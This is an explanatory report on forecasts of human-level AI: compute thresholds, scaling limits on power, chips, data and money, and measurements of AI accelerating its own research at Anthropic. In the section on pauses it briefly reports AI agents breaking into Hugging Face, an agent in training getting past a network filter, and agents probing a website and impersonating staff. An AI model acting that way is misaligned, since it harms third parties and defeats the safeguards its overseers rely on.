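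In GATE, investment in chips and research raises effective compute. AI can do a task once the effective compute used in training passes that task's threshold. Developers also need enough chips to run the trained systems, so automation depends on the total supply of compute as well as the largest training run. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which lead to further automation.

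As an illustration, if the thresholds were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁷ to 10³⁵ FLOP, each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another eighth of all tasks. If the highest threshold were 10⁴¹ FLOP instead, each tenfold increase would automate only a fourteenth.

GATE can show how automation and investment might reinforce each other and affect growth before full automation. The user must supply the compute thresholds for automation, so the model cannot show how much compute full automation requires. The evidence for the highest thresholds comes from arguments like Cotra's or Barnett and Besiroglu's.

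### Closing the gap

Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, near the median of Cotra's estimates. Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With efficiency tripling every year, one FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 3⁶, or 729, FLOP did in 2020. A run of Grok 4's size with 2026 methods would therefore be equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is short of the requirement by a factor of about 270,000, or 5.4 powers of ten.

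If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the gap closes in 5.4 / log₁₀ *g* years. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 15x a year and the gap would close in 4.6 years, or in 2031 counting from the end of 2026. If efficiency and spending stayed flat and only chips became cheaper, effective compute would grow 1.5x a year and the gap would close in 2057. The table also gives the wait for other requirements.

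| Requirement at 2020 efficiency | Gap in powers of ten | 15x a year | 3x a year | 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP (short horizon) | 1.4 | 1 year | 3 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁵ (near the median) | 5.4 | 5 years | 11 years | 31 years |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 8.4 | 7 years | 18 years | 48 years |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 11.4 | 10 years | 24 years | 65 years |

Even the longest wait in the table ends before 2100.

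The rate of algorithmic progress affects both the size of the present gap and how fast it closes. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year since 2020 and continued to do so, the remaining gap would be only 3.6 powers of ten and would close in two and a half years. If efficiency had not improved at all, the gap would be 8.3 powers of ten and would take 12 years to close with computing growing 5x a year.

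The table omits the lifetime hypothesis because effective compute is already more than 300 times its typical requirement of 10²⁷. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so Cotra seems to have been right to give that hypothesis a low weight. If the short-horizon hypothesis is also wrong, that should become clear within a few years. Each hypothesis that fails would shift weight toward the larger requirements, but the table suggests that this would make the forecast date later by years or decades, not centuries.

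### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's use of computing reflects the materials and history of biology. An engineered mind would work differently, so he saw no reason for its computing needs to resemble those of a brain, a lifetime or evolution. In his view, how much compute is enough depends mainly on how well the designers understand what they are building, and new ideas can change that abruptly.

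Yudkowsky made the second part of this argument in an imagined dialogue, quoted in *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's original essay. If steady progress had made algorithms 50 times more efficient over some period, researchers with the old methods and 50 times as much compute should be able to match any modern result. But they could not have matched modern deep learning with the methods that came before it. The experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give this some support, because the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so no single multiplier described it.

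The objection has so far mattered less for forecasting dates than it might have. Astral Codex Ten argues that no change of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has occurred since 2020, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. Yudkowsky was still right that Cotra's dates were probably too late. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to reach human-level AI, he expected researchers to find better ones first. So his argument, if correct, makes human-level AI before 2100 more likely.

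Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method useful for setting limits. The computing a human brain does in a lifetime is a plausible lower limit for 2020 methods, and the total done over the course of evolution is a generous upper limit. The two differ by 17 powers of ten, but if the computing used grew tenfold a year, developers would reach them only 17 years apart. The anchors can therefore support a forecast that covers a century even if they are poor guides to the exact requirement.

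The upper limit matters most for 2100, and it may be too low. Evolution produced human intelligence, but it may have been lucky, and nobody could make the calculation on a planet where it had failed. Cotra's total counts the computing in animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world in which they lived and competed. A developer would have to simulate enough of that world or find a substitute. Cotra also acknowledged that she might have underestimated the computing needed to reproduce the simplest early animals.

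Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, raised a different objection, that Cotra's model amounts to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more transistors on each chip, will continue indefinitely. If compute keeps growing exponentially, developers will eventually be able to afford any requirement, including a rerun of evolution. The objection is weak against requirements within a few powers of ten of what present systems use, because higher spending and better algorithms could meet those without much help from cheaper chips. It is much stronger against the bottom row of the table, where 65 years of growth at 1.5x a year would mean getting about 270 billion times as much computing for each dollar.

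## Can the growth continue, and what if it slows?

Training compute cannot keep growing at today's rate until 2100. If it grew fivefold a year for 74 years, it would multiply by more than 10⁵¹. The case for human-level AI this century therefore depends on how far AI gets before growth slows and how much growth remains afterward.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed public estimate of how far training can scale. It estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

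| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, it would reach that size in late 2029.

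### Electric power

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on growth. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts (MW). A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that calculating with shorter numbers would double efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

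Construction has kept up so far. According to the study, sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, and the first has already passed 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in November. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, one site would reach 6 GW around the end of 2028.

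The same trend also shows why growth must slow soon afterward. If the trend continued, a single site would need 477 GW by early 2034, equal to the average combined output of all power stations in the United States in 2023.

Grid delays are a bigger obstacle to more power than money is. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a transmission line typically takes about ten, and new plants in the United States have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers paid for new power stations themselves, power would cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips in 2030.

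### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to its processor, and factories need special equipment to package the two together. In 2024, memory and packaging limited production more than the processors did, and Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee to set a record in July with computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, capacity would double about every ten months, compared with every seven months in the recent past. If the ten-month pace held, one site would reach the equivalent of 20 million H100s in early 2030. A developer could also combine several sites.

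Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would give them a one-time three- to fivefold increase.

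Chipmakers have relied on a similar shift. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay by the careers organization 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), estimates that AI chips now take about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, supply could grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

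The essay suggests that ASML, at full capacity, might support only 20 percent more chips each year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30 percent a year, compute would grow by about 50 percent a year, and growth that now takes one year would take four. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the last six years would take another 20 to 25 years.

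These estimates of what suppliers could do assume that demand for AI stays near its present path. If AI earned trillions of dollars a year, ASML and its suppliers would have a strong reason to expand faster. But training engineers and building factories for such complex machines would still take years.

### Data and delays

The largest known text datasets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held roughly 500 trillion. Under the Hoffmann scaling law, a developer with 30 times more text would train a model 30 times larger, so the web has enough text for a training run using about 900 times more compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI reached its higher estimates by adding images and video, whose value for teaching a model to reason is uncertain.

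Models can also generate their own training data. If a program can check the answers, a developer can keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. 80,000 Hours considers the data problem largely solved for this reason. *Slowdown After 2028* is more skeptical, because there are signs that such training mostly brings out abilities the model had already gained from human text. If so, a shortage of text could still limit progress in areas where no program can check the work.

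Communication delays are a more distant limit. A model trains on one batch of data at a time, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can process a larger batch at once, but very large batches improve the model little more than smaller ones do. The minimum training time is therefore roughly the number of batches times the number of layers times the delay per layer.

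Epoch AI calculated that these delays would limit a nine-month training run to somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, which is 15 to 500 times the size it expected for 2030. Spreading a run across the United States need not lower this limit, because signals between distant sites would take about a tenth of a second per update, which still allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. Faster connections or models with fewer layers would raise the limit.

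### Money

The cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In July 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street expected about $730 billion of capital spending on AI that year, up from the $485 billion forecast in January. Not all of this pays for training, but total spending is already on the scale described in the 2024 study.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that, according to Epoch AI, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow is growing 23 percent. Epoch AI expected spending to exceed that cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so by the second quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after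 capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

These companies remain very profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet recently did to raise $85 billion. A case study of Anthropic, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The same page puts investment in AI computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If the economy grew 5 percent a year and this investment grew 70 percent, the investment would reach 10 percent of output in about four years.

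Investors would accept that only if AI earned enough to justify it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading developers' revenue has more than tripled every year for over four years, to about $100 billion a year. Four more years of tripling would bring it to roughly $8 trillion. Revenue on that scale would probably require AI that could do a large share of office work, so funding in the 2030s depends on the same AI progress it is meant to produce.

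The 2024 forecast has held up well. In its later report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that growth would probably continue to 2030. It considered the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown to be a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. The evidence that growth will continue at the present rate after 2030 is much weaker.

### Ord's case for slowing after 2027

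The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, even if compute keeps growing. He argues that developers have shifted to ways of using compute that give poorer returns. His essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines charts that OpenAI published for o1. Scores on a mathematics contest rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but the gain was only about half as large when the compute went to reinforcement learning as when it went to thinking time. A gain that took 100 times more thinking would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

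One reason is that reinforcement learning provides little information for the compute it uses. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write many thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

Reinforcement learning still produced fast progress because developers began by using so little compute for it. If it accounts for 1 percent of training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by 9 percent. If it accounts for half, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times larger. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

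Longer thinking makes every answer more expensive, and the hardest problems need a great deal of it. OpenAI's models produced more than 100 billion tokens to reach their claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and few tasks are worth that much computation.

Researchers at Epoch AI have replied that the extra cost of inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it, need not last. A new ability may at first require very long answers, but later models can do the same with much less computation. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If an ability were 100 times too expensive for ordinary use and its price fell tenfold a year, it would become affordable in two years.

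Ord's argument concerns the cost of reaching new abilities, while the reply concerns the cost of repeating old ones, so both could be right. Falling prices would spread each advance quickly, but the next advance might still require an enormous increase in compute. Results from 2026 show little sign of a slowdown so far. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours essay's author forecast that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. By September 2026, models had saturated even its hardest set of problems. But mathematics is a favorable case because programs can check the answers.

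### Pauses, bans, war and financial crashes

Developers can also slow down by choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

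By November 17, Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both newer than the models available in September. The pause didn't keep new models off the market for long, though these releases don't show when OpenAI resumed training. Safety incidents have also continued. In October, AI agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

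In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more lasting slowdown. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but President Trump said the United States would not slow down. No agreement yet limits how fast the leading companies may increase their compute.

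A ban on very large training runs might be easy to enforce at first. Few companies can make the chips, and Epoch AI can already track many large data centers from satellite images and building permits. But better algorithms would steadily weaken the ban. If efficiency tripled every year, then after five and a half years, a result that originally took 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take no more compute than Grok 4 did. To keep the ban effective, regulators would have to lower the limit repeatedly or restrict research as well.

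War could slow the growth more abruptly. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25 percent. 80,000 Hours expects an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of new AI chips. Developers could keep using the chips they had, and factories elsewhere might restore some supply within a couple of years. The conflict might even increase investment in AI if governments came to see AI as a military necessity.

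A financial crash would mainly reduce the size of training runs. If investors cut the largest run to a tenth of its planned size, developers would need about eight years to recover the loss with compute doubling every 2.5 years, or about 33 years with compute doubling every ten. A single crash, war or temporary pause could easily make a forecast for 2030 wrong, but it would prevent human-level AI before 2100 only if growth afterward was very slow or the disruption was permanent.

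### If fast growth ends in 2030

Suppose developers reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, and rapid growth then ends. The largest training run would equal about 1.2 × 10³⁴ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. By 2100, effective compute would grow about 270 million-fold if it doubled every 2.5 years, or 128-fold if it doubled every ten years. The table shows when each path would meet the requirements from Cotra's report, and adds a path with the 50 percent annual growth that 80,000 Hours considers possible for physical compute.

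| Requirement at 2020 efficiency | 50% a year | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ FLOP (near the median) | 2035 | 2038 | 2061 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2052 | 2063 | After 2100 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2069 | 2088 | After 2100 |

If compute doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow 32 percent a year, far below the present rate, but it would still reach even the evolution estimate before 2100. On the slowest path, it would reach only about 1.5 × 10³⁶ FLOP by then. The forecast for 2100 on that path depends almost entirely on how much compute human-level AI needs, which nobody knows to within several powers of ten.

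The dates also depend on the starting point. If algorithms had not improved at all since 2020, the 2030 run would amount to only 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Doubling every 2.5 years from there would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in 2077, but not 10³⁸ FLOP this century.

### How efficient can chips become?

Physics limits how much of this growth can come from better chips. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

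E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so each one takes about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 100 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The room for improvement is much smaller than this suggests, because a single operation erases many bits, and real chips also lose energy in their wires and through leaking current.

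Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated these losses in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips. Their central estimate was that it could become about 200 times more efficient than it was then. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts recent improvement at about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

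The slowest path, 128-fold growth over 70 years, would use most of that 200-fold gain and need no extra power or better algorithms. However, chips will have used up part of the gain by 2030.

The 270 million-fold path would need much more. Even if chips can still improve by the full 200-fold, a further increase of about 1.3 million-fold would have to come from elsewhere. If developers got all of it from more power, a 6 GW training run would grow to about 8,000 terawatts, hundreds of times humanity's present energy use. If they instead used ten times more power, or 60 GW, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 130,000, which would take an improvement of 18 percent a year for 70 years.

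This is well below the 30 percent a year that Cotra assumed in 2020, and that assumption proved far too low for the following years. But progress in algorithms depends partly on growth in compute, so if compute growth slows, algorithmic progress could slow too. The supply of researchers might also stop growing. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and that later discoveries tend to take more work than earlier ones.

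New hardware could raise the limit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy than the minimum Landauer's formula gives for ordinary computers, but nobody has built one that competes with conventional chips. The 270 million-fold path needs decades of steady progress in algorithms or a replacement for CMOS, though not necessarily a reversible computer.

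### Why the next few years matter more

If human-level AI requires crossing an unknown compute threshold, developers are most likely to cross it while compute is growing fastest, so the chance of reaching human-level AI is not spread evenly over the years to 2100. 80,000 Hours applies this argument to the years until about 2030.

Suppose the threshold for human-level AI is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range of effective compute that developers have yet to reach. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute would pass through 4.7 such ranges in the four years to the end of 2030. If it then doubled every ten years, it would pass through only 2.1 more in the following 70 years, so more than two-thirds of the chance of success by 2100 would fall before 2031. If it instead doubled every 2.5 years, it would pass through 8.4 more, and about 36 percent of the chance would fall before 2031.

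The essay puts the probability of AGI in the next few years at about 40 percent if there is no major pause, with another 30 percent for a slower path that reaches AGI before 2036. Its author warns that these figures can move by 25 points from day to day.

Epoch AI's 2023 compute-based forecast has a similar shape. It puts the most likely year for transformative AI at 2029 but the median at 2045. The cumulative probability rises from 18 percent by 2030 to 34 percent by 2035, or about three points a year. In the 2090s it rises by less than half a point a year, reaching 78 percent by 2100.

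On those figures, if transformative AI had not arrived by 2035 and nothing else had changed, the chance of it arriving by 2100 would fall from 78 percent to 67 percent. If it had not arrived by 2045 either, the chance would fall to 56 percent, which would weaken the claim about 2100 considerably but still leave it more likely than not.

In the threshold model, success depends only on compute. But some missing ingredients, such as a better way for models to learn from a few examples, may depend more on time. 80,000 Hours estimates that fundamental advances comparable to deep learning or the transformer have occurred roughly once a decade. At that rate, there would be about seven more between 2030 and 2100. However, deep learning and the transformer arrived while computing power was growing quickly, so there might be fewer advances if that growth slows.

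## How far is AI speeding up its own development?

Most projections of effective compute assume that people improve algorithms at a steady rate, but AI systems now do part of that work. If each improvement in AI speeds up further AI research, progress could accelerate even if chips and budgets grew no faster than before. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

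### When research feeds on itself

Better AI adds to the labor available for research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists describe the balance with an equation of this kind:

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises.

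If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and every doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, then R grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β). How this rate changes as A grows depends on the returns parameter, r = λ/β.

| Value of r | Time for each further doubling of efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Longer than the last | Progress continues but slows down |
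| Exactly 1 | The same as the last | Steady exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Shorter than the last | Progress accelerates until something else limits it |

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 percent more time.

Research also needs compute for experiments, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. If research effort is R = L^α × K^(1−α), where L is labor and K is experimental compute, then only the labor part grows with A when K stays fixed. In that case, progress accelerates only if α × r is greater than 1.

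A rough calculation shows how uncertain it is whether the loop accelerates. While growth is steady, r equals the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of research effort's. A common estimate is that efficiency triples every year. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.9x a year between 2021 and early 2025, and training compute grew about 5x a year. On these figures, r is about 1.7 if only labor matters, and the loop accelerates. If labor and compute matter equally, α × r is about 0.5 and the loop slows down. If efficiency instead improves 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, equal weights make α × r almost exactly 1. One company's headcount is a poor stand-in for the world's research labor, but only much better data could settle whether the true value is above or below 1.

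A value below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, but AI could still speed up research considerably while it took over more of the work.

### Two models of the loop

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model extends Cotra's approach and covers the feedback loop across the whole economy. Its main assumption, set out in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, is that the effective compute used in training determines what AI can do. As in GATE, automation further increases effective compute. In Davidson's model, this happens through investment, cheaper chips and better algorithms.

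The model measures takeoff as the time between AI that can automate 20 percent of economic tasks and AI that can automate all of them. That time depends on how much more effective compute the second system needs (the difficulty gap) and on how fast developers cross that gap.

| Case | Difficulty gap | Growth in effective compute | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10x | 100x a year | About 6 months |
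| Median | About 3,000x | 20x a year | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million-fold | 3x a year | About 16 years |

In the median case, AI doubles the pace at which algorithms improve and compute gets cheaper, while spending grows more slowly than before. As a result, growth in effective compute rises only from about 10x a year to 20x. According to the slides, the model ignores data and any delay between developing AI and using it. Their forecast is that the step from full automation to superintelligence would more likely than not take less than 12 months, though a shortage of compute for experiments could make it longer.

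The AI Futures Project focuses on research inside AI companies. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers if it could not have both. The model then tracks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

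The hard part is deciding how good AI must be to qualify as an automated coder. The first version of the model used METR's time horizons, although nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives in August. One uses AI revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a gain that doubles every five months, and a required uplift of 20x. On these estimates, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

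The three methods gave similar dates. After weighing them and other evidence, the forecasters published these dates for the automated coder, assuming developers go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
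| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the newest models followed the faster time-horizon trend.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a piece of work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution.

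Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its overall pace of development. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7x from the later system card for Haiku 5.5.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but privately thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks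 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's estimate

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and the test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

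The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the 1.7 times in the system card because of unreleased models.

The result depends on how METR analyzes the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across other reasonable choices, and 1.4x when the trend includes models from every developer. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

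Part of the rise may also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user replotted the AECI scores and suggested that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old rate. If so, progress has still accelerated somewhat, but there is less reason to expect the acceleration to continue at the same pace.

Scores on an index like this one rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the yearly rise in score means squaring the yearly growth factor in effective compute. If the old rate was 15x a year, the new one is 225x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute still grew 5x a year, better methods would have to contribute 45x a year instead of 3x. Either Anthropic's methods improved extraordinarily fast, or part of the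 measured rise comes from something else, such as training aimed at the skills the benchmarks test.

METR acknowledges that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

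Employees' own estimates suggest a much larger effect on individuals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

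Even if the 12x figure is accurate, it does not mean that progress is 12 times faster. In a reply to a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader writes that cheaper code lets a company test more product ideas, but the company finds good ones about as often as before. The compute available for experiments also limits progress. If labor and compute matter equally and λ is 1, then with 12 times the labor and no extra compute, algorithms would improve about 3.5 times as fast.

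METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. However, its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### What outsiders can check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted information.

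Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

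That may be a good reason to keep the details secret, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment and one noisy index. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the published report "is missing too much". Critics also question METR's independence, because it can investigate a company only with that company's cooperation. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

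### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

On November 10, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. Previously, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

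Kokotajlo's group first estimated from METR's figures that AI was causing a 1.7x acceleration. If the causes of a doubling multiply together, the part due to AI is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the probability of this much acceleration by November below 4 percent. The 1.7x estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, although most measures of progress had so far lagged behind that scenario.

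The group then estimated the arrival date in six ways.

| Method | What it does | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Extends staff reports of their own speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
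| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing research speedup that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain acceleration | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

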